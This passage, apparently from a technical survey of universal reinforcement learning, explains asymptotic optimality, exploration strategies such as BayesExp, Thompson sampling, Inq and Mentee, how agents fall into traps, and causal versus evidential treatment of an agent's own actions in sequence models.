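| Presses R at exactly steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise L | No | No | Yes |
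| Plays in blocks that double in length, and presses only R in block $n$ with probability $1/n$ | No | Yes | No |

The first player's gap at step $t$ is at most $0.3/t$, because the value averages over the coin toss the player is about to make. The second player's gap is at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 at each power of two, but these steps become increasingly rare. The third player becomes less and less likely to be in a bad block, but with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks, each as long as all the earlier blocks combined.

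The gap is measured from the agent's own history, including its mistakes. In the two-world trap, both levers give the same reward after the first press, so the gap is zero from the second step on. Every policy there is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, even one whose first press rules out all reward. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is unavoidable for agents that learn in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

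### What a deterministic agent cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter study deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They prove that no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a machine on which L always pays 0.5 and R pays nothing, and suppose that a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
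2. At the start of a run of three R presses, the policy's value is at most 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36. The gap must vanish, so after some step $T$ the policy never presses R three times in a row.
3. Build a second machine that behaves identically up to step $T$. After that, three consecutive presses of R unlock a reward of 1 for every later press of R.
4. The policy never unlocks the reward, so it sees the same percepts on both machines and earns at most 0.5. Pressing R throughout is worth at least 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the gap never falls below 0.22.

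A strongly optimal deterministic agent has to stop exploring, and the environment can then change without the agent noticing. A random agent can avoid this by pressing R with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$. The gap on the first machine then vanishes, but three presses in a row still occur infinitely often, because their probability is about $1/t$ and the sum of $1/t$ diverges.

Weak asymptotic optimality permits endless exploration, but no computable deterministic policy achieves it, because one environment in the class runs a copy of the agent's program and rewards every action except the one the program outputs.

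Whether a policy can be weakly optimal also depends on the discount. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, even an incomputable one. Suppose that L gives a reward of 0.5 and R gives 0.25, but pressing R at every step from $t$ to $2t$ might unlock a reward of 1. If it does, the horizon is long enough that pressing R throughout has a value of at least 0.625, compared with 0.5 for pressing L. But to find out, the agent must explore for as long as it has already lived. If it keeps doing this, its average gap from the optimal value doesn't vanish, and if it stops, it may miss the reward.

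### Why AIXI explores too little

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to every fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always pays 0.5. A risky action pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives a prior weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action never pays, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$

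At step 0, trying the risky action is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early. Now suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward. The weight of the hypothesis that the action never gives reward rises to 102/103. Even if the action had the maximum value under every other hypothesis, another try would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries again, even if the action starts to give reward at step 101.

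Asymptotic optimality requires good performance in every environment of the class, including those the agent considers improbable. The agent here can fail this requirement even though its prior isn't dogmatic and it is right, by its own estimates, that another test isn't worth the lost reward.

In some classes Bayes-optimal agents do succeed. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing in a class if its value gap goes to zero in every environment of the class along every infinite history, even one the policy would never produce. In 2002 he proved that if some policy $\pi'$ is self-optimizing, then an optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ for the Bayes mixture also becomes optimal. The proof uses the linearity of value. Since $\pi^*_\xi$ does at least as well as $\pi'$ in the mixture,

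$$w(\mu \mid h)\big[V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big] \le \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi'}_\nu\big]$$

The right-hand side goes to zero, and the weight of the true environment $\mu$ does not, so the gap on the left must vanish.

Few classes meet the condition. In the earlier example, the player doesn't know whether R pays with probability 0.4 or 0.9, and learns nothing about R by pressing L, which pays with probability 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing R at once loses 0.03 in expected reward if R pays with probability 0.4, and never testing it loses 0.2 if R pays with probability 0.9. Delaying the test incurs part of both losses. So no policy is self-optimizing. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the loss from a fixed number of tests shrinks to zero and the problem disappears.

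### Agents that keep exploring

Asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve than self-optimization because the agent chooses its own history and can gather the evidence it needs. For deterministic computable environments and geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. It lists the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At step $n$, it has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. These bursts take up about 100 of its first million steps.

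Each refuted environment stays refuted, and the agent never refutes the true one, so its model eventually stops changing. If the final model led to large average losses, infinitely many bursts would begin at points where following the true optimal policy would expose the model's error. Eventually, one burst would match that policy by chance for long enough to refute the model. But the final model is never refuted, so the average loss must go to zero.

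Exploring now and then isn't enough. Suppose pressing R reveals something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ makes an exploratory press of R at those steps only once on average, even over infinitely many steps.

**BayesExp**, from Tor Lattimore's thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, acts Bayes-optimally unless the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. When it does, the agent follows the most informative policy for about one effective horizon. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so exploration phases become rare. In the example with the risky action, if the agent doesn't try again until step 1,000, the chance that the action now gives a reward is about 0.9%, and one test yields 0.07 bits on average. A Bayes-optimal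 agent never runs this test, but BayesExp does once the threshold is low enough.

**Thompson sampling.** William Thompson proposed this method for bandits in 1933. The version by Leike and colleagues repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random according to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow an optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, the effective horizon at a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero over time.

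In the example with the ordinary and generous machines, the agent first draws "generous" with probability 0.1. If it does, it presses R for 44 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1%, which is more than enough to tell payout rates of 0.4 and 0.9 apart.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The posterior weights settle down, and the hypotheses that keep substantial weight come to agree with the truth about what Thompson sampling itself will experience. Each of them also has a substantial chance of being drawn, so they must agree about what one another's optimal policies would achieve. For a typical draw $\rho$, this gives

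$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu$$

The policy the agent follows is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, even if $\rho$ is false.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw. In the counterexample by Leike and colleagues, a better reward might become available after taking an action α twice in a row. The agent must keep testing this. After the first α it would do better to turn back, but it takes the second α anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, this leaves a gap of at least 0.045 infinitely often. (Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues leave that question open.)

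Exploration can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose there are 100 possible machines. On all of them, lever 1 gives a reward of 0.99. On each machine, a different one of 100 other levers gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, always pressing lever 1 earns 1 less than the optimal policy. Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1 and earns about 50 less than the optimal policy, even if it rules out each wrong hypothesis after a single press.

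In 2016, nobody knew whether a randomized policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that one can, as long as the agent's effective horizon is bounded. The paper's agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It decides at each step whether to explore instead of committing to a long burst of exploration, so exploring reduces its value only slightly as the probability of exploring goes to zero.

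These guarantees differ in which discounts they allow:

| Agent | Optimality | Environments | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak | Deterministic, computable | Constant (geometric discount) |
| BayesExp | Weak | Countable class, may be random | Grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Countable class, may be random | Any summable discount |
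| Inq | Strong | All computable, may be random | Bounded |

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) presents an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step when the class of environments is finite. The agent uses optimism, as UCRL2 does.

AIQI, a more recent agent, learns the values of actions without a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that its gap eventually stays within a chosen $\varepsilon$ if its predictor gives the truth positive weight (a "grain of truth"). The proof bounds the gap by what the agent could gain by changing only its current action, plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap at the next step. If this one-step gain is at most $\delta$ from now on, the gap is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

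### When asymptotic optimality gives sublinear regret

An asymptotically optimal agent may still have linear regret because of its early mistakes. Leike and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call recoverability. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

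The first term is the best value still attainable after acting optimally from the start, and the second is the same quantity after following $\pi$ instead. The difference between them must go to zero over time, even for the worst $\pi$.

Their theorem states that a policy has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discount meets three conditions:

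- Every weight is positive. Otherwise the agent can waste the steps that don't count.
- The weights never increase, since an agent can also waste steps that count for little compared with their neighbors.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. With a horizon proportional to its age, the agent might spend a constant share of its life exploring.

The proof compares $\pi$ with any competitor late in the run:

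1. By asymptotic optimality, the value of $\pi$ is close to the best value attainable from its own histories.
2. By recoverability, that is close to the best value attainable from the competitor's histories.
3. The competitor can't do better than the best value attainable from its own histories, so late in the run $\pi$ does nearly as well.
4. The conditions on the discount turn this comparison of discounted values into one of total rewards.

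The second step fails in an environment with a trap. Suppose the agent has pressed the wrong lever in the two-world trap. Its value and the best value from its history are both 0, so the first step holds. But if a competitor pressed the right lever, the best value from its history is 1, and this difference never shrinks. So the agent is asymptotically optimal even though it loses 1 relative to the competitor at every step.

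Recoverability depends on the discount as well as the environment. In the earlier example, two rooms are joined by a door that opens one time in 20. If one room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9, being in the wrong room reduces the best attainable value from 1 to 0.31, no matter how many steps the agent has taken. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the agent never gets permanently stuck. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value would be 0.98, and the loss approaches zero as the horizon grows.

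The theorem is hard to use with the two most familiar discounts. Geometric discounting satisfies the three conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy, while power discounting violates the third condition. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age.

The converse of the theorem is false. A player who presses the worse lever only at powers of two does so 20 times in the first million steps and has a regret of 6, but the gap at those steps never vanishes. Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. If one action gives a reward of 1 once and then nothing, and another gives 0.05 at every step forever, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the first action.

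Daniil Ryabko and Hutter earlier used a related condition, value-stability, for long-run average reward. Roughly, an environment is value-stable if an agent can return to the best average reward after any history of $k$ steps, with a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. Sunehag and Hutter call the condition restrictive.

None of these theorems bounds how long learning takes. For a finite class of $N$ environments, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag proved in 2013 that, with high probability, the gap exceeds a fixed tolerance on at most order $N\log^2 N$ steps. Some dependence on $N$ is unavoidable, since finding the one lever among $N$ that gives reward takes about $N/2$ presses on average. Like the theorems above, this bound measures the gap from the agent's own history, so steps spent in an inescapable trap don't count as errors.

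### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries dangerous actions

An agent can be asymptotically optimal inside a trap, and Cohen and colleagues show that requiring asymptotic optimality also drives agents toward traps. Their main assumption, "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1. This still allows occasional rewards of 1, even infinitely many.

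They call an event accessible infinitely often if some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem says that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. The proof first shows that the agent must try everything:

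1. Suppose that the agent tries some sequence of actions only $n$ times, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Consider an environment that matches the true one until the sequence has been tried $n+1$ times and gives a reward of 1 forever afterward.
3. This environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. But the agent sees the same percepts as in the true environment and never makes the last attempt. Its value stays below 1 while the best value is 1, which is a contradiction.
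4. The agent therefore tries the sequence infinitely often. If each attempt destroys it with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Only situations that recur with positive frequency count.

Cohen and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". "Incapacitated" suggests more than the theorem proves, because the theorem's condition is met by an agent locked in a cell but also by one whose owner has fenced off the cliff. The theorem gives no timescale, and it requires the agent's environment class to include the environment with the hidden reward. A designer who could safely exclude such environments would avoid the conclusion but give up the guarantee for all computable environments.

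### Weaker goals and advisers

A commenter in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggests giving up asymptotic optimality and accepting the judgment of a Bayes-optimal agent, which can decide that a dangerous test isn't worth the risk. The reply is that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so Bayes-optimality alone implies little about how much an agent will learn or how safe it will be.

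Another response is to let someone who knows the dangers do the exploring. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can ask an adviser to act in its place. The environment may contain traps, but it must be one of finitely many MDPs, each with finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues describe the method, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the adviser take it there, and the adviser must always have some chance of choosing the best action. The adviser must also avoid fatal actions, since in the two-world trap an adviser who is right only half the time would do no better than choosing at random.

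Copying actions state by state doesn't work with histories, because no history occurs twice. Cohen and colleagues instead propose Mentee, a Bayesian agent that learns both its environment and its mentor's policy. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain, and otherwise maximizes expected reward. Suppose that the effective horizon is bounded, and that the prior has finite entropy and includes the true environment and the mentor's policy. Then, with probability 1, the probability of asking for help goes to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor $\pi^h$ would from the same history:

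$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0$$

The mentor needn't be an expert. But this guarantee also starts from the agent's own history, so Mentee could satisfy it while in a trap where the mentor would earn nothing either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and Mentee may still enter a trap because it has wrongly generalized from what it has seen.

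Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 cells with walls, reward dispensers and traps that give a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into a trap. The comparison didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much from exploring less.

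## Deciding whether an agent's own actions count as evidence

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, not as evidence about the environment. A language model trained on records of human behavior doesn't make this distinction, because it predicts both people's actions and the world's responses with one probability distribution. Anyone who uses such a model as an agent has to decide whether its own actions count as evidence.

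### Two predictions from one model

In a constructed example, an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Each describes both the machine and the agent's own behavior:

| Hypothesis | Agent presses L | Either lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rich machine | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Poor machine | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If we intervene, meaning we treat the press as set from outside, both hypotheses keep their weight of 0.5, and the chance of a payout is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 for either lever. If we instead condition on the press, pressing L raises the weight of the rich machine to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the predicted chance of a payout is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Pressing R lowers the weight to 0.1 and the predicted chance to 0.35. Conditioning therefore makes L look much better, although the choice of lever doesn't affect the chance of a payout on either machine.

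With $s$ for the hypothesis, the two predictions are

$$P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Conditioning on $a$ and intervening with $\mathrm{do}(a)$ give the same predictions if every hypothesis gives the action the same probability, which is why the policy cancels out of AIXI's posterior.

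Conditioning is correct for an observer. If many players behave as the hypotheses say, those who press L win 75% of the time. But an agent that chooses L because 0.75 is more than 0.35 will press L on both machines and win 55% of the time.

Experience may not correct the error. Suppose the machine is poor, and the agent keeps pressing L and conditioning on its presses. Each press multiplies the agent's odds that the machine is rich by 9, while the payouts divide those odds by only about 1.8 per press on average. The agent becomes certain that the machine pays 80% of the time, when it actually pays 30%.

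Intervening requires knowledge that the joint distribution doesn't contain. A single machine that pays with probability 0.75 on L and 0.35 on R would produce the same one-round records as the two hypotheses if players chose between L and R by tossing a coin. Intervening on that machine also gives 0.75 and 0.35, because its lever affects the payout.

### Delusions in sequence models

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace errors in sequence models to treating the model's own actions as evidence. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not on the prize's location, learns that each box is chosen half the time and that a prize always follows. This is accurate for the expert. When the model picks a box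 at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, but the true chance is 1/2. Treating the model's choice as an intervention, which is not evidence of where the prize is, gives the correct 1/2.

The problem persists when the model can learn from rewards. In another example, one of five levers gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best lever and presses it 60% of the time, and each other lever 10% of the time. Suppose the model presses lever 3 and gets no reward. This should divide the odds that lever 3, rather than any other given lever, is the best by 3. But a model that conditions on its own press also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to press a lever if it is the best. The unrewarded press therefore doubles the odds.

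Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs, and in one it pressed the same wrong lever 19 times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it pressed the best lever at least eight times in the last ten rounds of every run. These runs illustrate the effect but are too few to measure its size. The corrected model only imitates the expert, so in a longer run it would press the best lever about 60% of the time.

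To act correctly, the model treats its past actions as interventions and its past observations as ordinary evidence. It can then draw a hypothesis from the resulting posterior and act as the expert would under that hypothesis, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

Training a neural network to do this requires two kinds of feedback. For observations, the network predicts the next one and is scored against what occurs. For actions, it predicts the expert's action, then samples and takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals the action they would have taken, and the network is scored on the probability it gave that action. The history continues with the network's action, so the network learns that its own actions don't reflect the expert's knowledge.

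This remedy needs an expert who can respond during training. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to learn from recordings alone. If the network takes a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because even if another recording contains the network's action, the hidden facts may have been different there.

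*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) instead has the imitator explore the environment and uses the resulting data to train a model that infers the hidden variable. The model then estimates that variable in the expert's recordings, and again when the imitator acts. This method requires access to the environment instead of live answers from the expert.

Delusion arises only if a hidden variable affects both actions and percepts. The effect is small if the observations soon reveal that variable.

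### Retraining a model on its own actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then treats its own guess as if someone who knew the author had written it, and repeats the claim with more confidence.

Their experiment uses a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change at random. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from experts who knew the full code. It therefore learned that once a player has set the last five switches, the lock opens. Douglas and colleagues then retrained it on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures:

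| Model | Gap between predicted and true chance of success | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Retraining made the model's predictions much more accurate but barely improved its play, because it still had no advance information about the last five settings.

Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. The padlock result doesn't contradict this, because the retraining data recorded whether the lock had opened. The model's text without any response from the world contains no such correction.

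An action can also be misleading evidence about the agent's own future behavior. In a game from the same paper, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds pay 1, starting with a heart pays 1 with probability 1/2, and anything else pays 0. Among random players, 1/8 start with a diamond and win, and 1/4 start with a heart and win. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would always pick diamonds again and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did so.

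Retraining on the games the model wins gradually fixes this. The odds of starting with a diamond go from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite MDP with a fixed number of steps and a single win-or-lose reward, if the initial policy gives every action positive probability. They leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

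### Causal and evidential rules for many steps

Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, and causal decision theory intervenes on it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both to agents that act repeatedly. Their model $\mu$ contains a hidden state that may influence the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They define three rules, which differ in how the agent predicts the next percept:

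- The action-evidential rule conditions on the next action, with $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$.
- The policy-evidential rule conditions on everything the agent would do until the end of a fixed lifetime $m$, with $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})$.
- The causal rule intervenes on the next action, with $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t},\mathrm{do}(a_t))$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on future actions does not change the prediction of the next percept, so a causal rule for whole policies would add nothing.

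Their causal rule differs from Ortega and colleagues' remedy in one important way. It intervenes only on the next action and still counts past actions as evidence. Suppose the agent in the two-hypothesis example has pressed L once and received nothing:

| Treatment of actions | Chance that L pays next | Chance that R pays next |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on past and next actions | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Intervene on the next action only (causal rule) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
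| Condition on past and next actions (action-evidential rule) | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The causal rule predicts 0.55 before the first press. Its prediction rises after a failure because it treats the agent's own press of L as stronger evidence than the missing payout. So a causal rule can still produce delusions about past actions.

Evidential and causal agents choose differently in the toxoplasmosis problem, which has only one step. A parasite makes people more likely to pet cats. Half the population is infected, and 80% of infected people pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting is worth 1 and infection is worth −10. Conditioning on the action gives petting an expected value of −7 and not petting −2, so an evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten. Intervening on the action gives −4 and −5, so a causal agent does.

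In a longer version, the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite at a cost of 4. An agent that doesn't go always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but only 20% of the time if it is infected. The action-evidential rule values skipping the doctor and not petting at about −4.3, so the agent goes. The policy-evidential rule takes the plan not to pet as evidence of good health before any kitten has appeared. This raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so the agent stays home. (The appendix prints one probability in this calculation as 20/31, but the correct figure is 10/31, which the final value uses.)

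Everitt and colleagues also extend Newcomb's problem. In one variant, the agent can pay \$300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuses, takes one box | Refuses, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
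| Newcomb with a look inside | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Indifferent to looking, takes both |
| Toxoplasmosis | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees the doctor | Skips the doctor | Sees the doctor |

The causal agent pays \$300,000 to commit itself to a choice that an evidential agent makes for free. The evidential agents refuse free information about the boxes' contents because they would take both boxes after seeing what was inside.

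Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by how much utility they obtain. They conclude that neither approach is adequate, since the causal rule loses in Newcomb's problem and the evidential rules lose in toxoplasmosis. But this standard depends on whether the correlation between the hidden state and the action would persist for an agent that follows the rule being judged, which the model $\mu$ doesn't specify. The two one-step problems differ in this respect even though they have the same causal graph, in which a hidden state influences the action and both influence the percept. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor would anticipate that agent's choice. In toxoplasmosis, the parasite affects people's urges, so an agent that refuses to pet the kitten on principle is no less likely to be infected.

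*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that the correlation is often real, because agents may share a design or arrive at similar solutions independently. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. If the copies choose alike with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting $5 - 4q$, so cooperation is better when $q$ exceeds 5/7. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own always defects. This is a good argument for conditioning when the model represents the correlation correctly, but conditioning can fail when the agent's actual choices don't follow the probabilities in its hypotheses, as in the lever example.

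### Joint AIXI and its learning theorems

Wyeth and Hutter study what happens if AIXI uses a joint model. Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$ is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures over complete sequences, here of alternating actions and percepts. Their map "env" turns any such joint model $\nu$ into an environment by keeping only its predictions of percepts. To find the probability of a percept sequence under given actions, we take the probability that $\nu$ gives each percept after the preceding history and action, and multiply these probabilities over all steps.

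Joint AIXI is a Bayes-optimal policy for $\mathrm{env}(\xi_U)$. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ with prior weight $w_i$ has the current weight $w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)/\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)$, which depends partly on the probabilities $\nu_i$ assigned to the agent's actions. (The printed formula omits $w_i$.) Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

If we average the two lever hypotheses and then apply env, we get 0.75 for L and 0.35 for R. If we apply env to each hypothesis and then average, we get 0.55 for both, because env removes the action probabilities before they can affect the weights. Wyeth and Hutter describe this second mixture as arguably more natural, but they use the first to define Joint AIXI.

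Conditioning is also harmless if the prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, as Self-AIXI's prior does. If each combination of a pressing habit and a payout rate had a weight of 1/4, a press of L would be evidence about the habit but not the payout rate, and both levers would stay at 0.55.

A universal class also protects against the lever delusion by containing the hypothesis that the agent always presses L and the machine pays 30% of the time. Even if this hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the rich machine's weight, it outweighs the rich machine after about ten presses on average. More generally, Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that predictions converge with probability 1 if a computable distribution generates the whole sequence. Joint AIXI's actions needn't come from any distribution in its class, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst possible sequence of actions.

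In the simplest environment that responds to actions, each percept is a bit that copies the action. For some action sequences, Joint AIXI's model never learns this. The result comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies sequences where every even bit repeats the bit before it. The paper proves that for some of these sequences, the probability that the universal distribution assigns to the repeated bit doesn't converge to 1.

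The cause is the probability lost to programs that print the sequence up to the action and then stop. On these sequences, such programs repeatedly regain a substantial share of the weight. When they do, the model might assign probability 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.0001 to the wrong one and the rest to no further output. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant. But it falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability of the entire percept sequence goes to zero. By contrast, AIXI's usual mixture gives that sequence at least the prior weight of the copying environment.

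Normalizing the probabilities removes this failure. In the example, the correct bit gets 0.6/0.6001, or about 0.9998. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized distribution learns any computable pattern in selected bits, however irregular the others are:

1. Run every program and stop it at its first violation of the pattern. This is possible because a computer can check the pattern.
2. Each stopped program now prints one finite string and halts. The total weight of programs that predict the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the weight of programs that print exactly this string and halt.
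3. Changing the last bit of a string changes that weight by at most a constant factor, so the same bound holds with the correct bit in place of the wrong one.
4. Along any infinite sequence, programs that print exactly the beginning and halt eventually have negligible weight compared with those that print at least the beginning. The wrong bit's share therefore goes to zero.

Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. In every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, the probability that the normalized joint model assigns to the next percept converges to 1 along any action sequence for which the interaction never stops. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it doesn't cover the two-lever machine, which pays at random. Whether a similar result holds for random environments is an open question.

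The negative result shows that a bad action sequence exists, but not that Joint AIXI would ever produce one. Any such sequence is incomputable, and the agent chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, even without normalization.

### Actions that the model considers impossible

Conditioning on an action of probability zero means dividing by zero. An agent that is certain it will press L therefore has no conditional prediction for R and can't compare the two actions. Intervening avoids the division, but it requires a separate specification of the reward for R, which every environment in the usual framework must provide.

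Everitt and colleagues require the model to give every action positive probability after every history that has positive probability. Because the agent's policy is deterministic, this makes the model wrong about the agent, which they accept. The universal distribution meets the requirement automatically. Even when the requirement is met, a complete policy over an infinite lifetime typically has probability zero. For example, if the model gives each of the policy's actions a probability of 0.9, the probability of following the policy for 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the probability of following it forever is zero. The policy-evidential rule therefore conditions on a policy only up to the agent's finite lifetime.

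If an action has positive probability, conditioning on it gives a well-defined prediction, but not necessarily a sensible one. In a constructed example, an agent assigns probability 0.999 to being sound and 0.001 to being faulty. If it is sound, it always presses lever L, which pays out with probability 0.8, although lever R would pay out with probability 0.9. If it is faulty, it presses either lever with equal probability and gets a payout only 10% of the time. The agent presses R only if it is faulty, so R has probability 0.0005, and conditioning on R predicts a payout with probability 0.1. Conditioning on L predicts about 0.8, so an agent that chooses this way never presses R, the better lever. Treating the press as an intervention leaves the probability of being faulty at 0.001 and predicts about 0.9 for R.

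Suppose instead that a sound agent picks a lever at random 1% of the time, and the model includes this. The prediction for R rises to 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 for L, so the agent tries R. But a faulty agent is still 100 times as likely as a sound one to press R at each step. Even if the first press yields a reward, the prediction for a second falls to about 0.48, and the agent goes back to L.

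## Putting the agent's own policy among its hypotheses

Most convergence theorems for Bayesian agents require the true environment to be in the agent's class. A world that contains a second AIXI is outside AIXI's class, because AIXI is incomputable. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players whose beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the Bayes-optimal policies of players who expect their opponents' policies to come from that class.

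### Why adding the missing policy doesn't help

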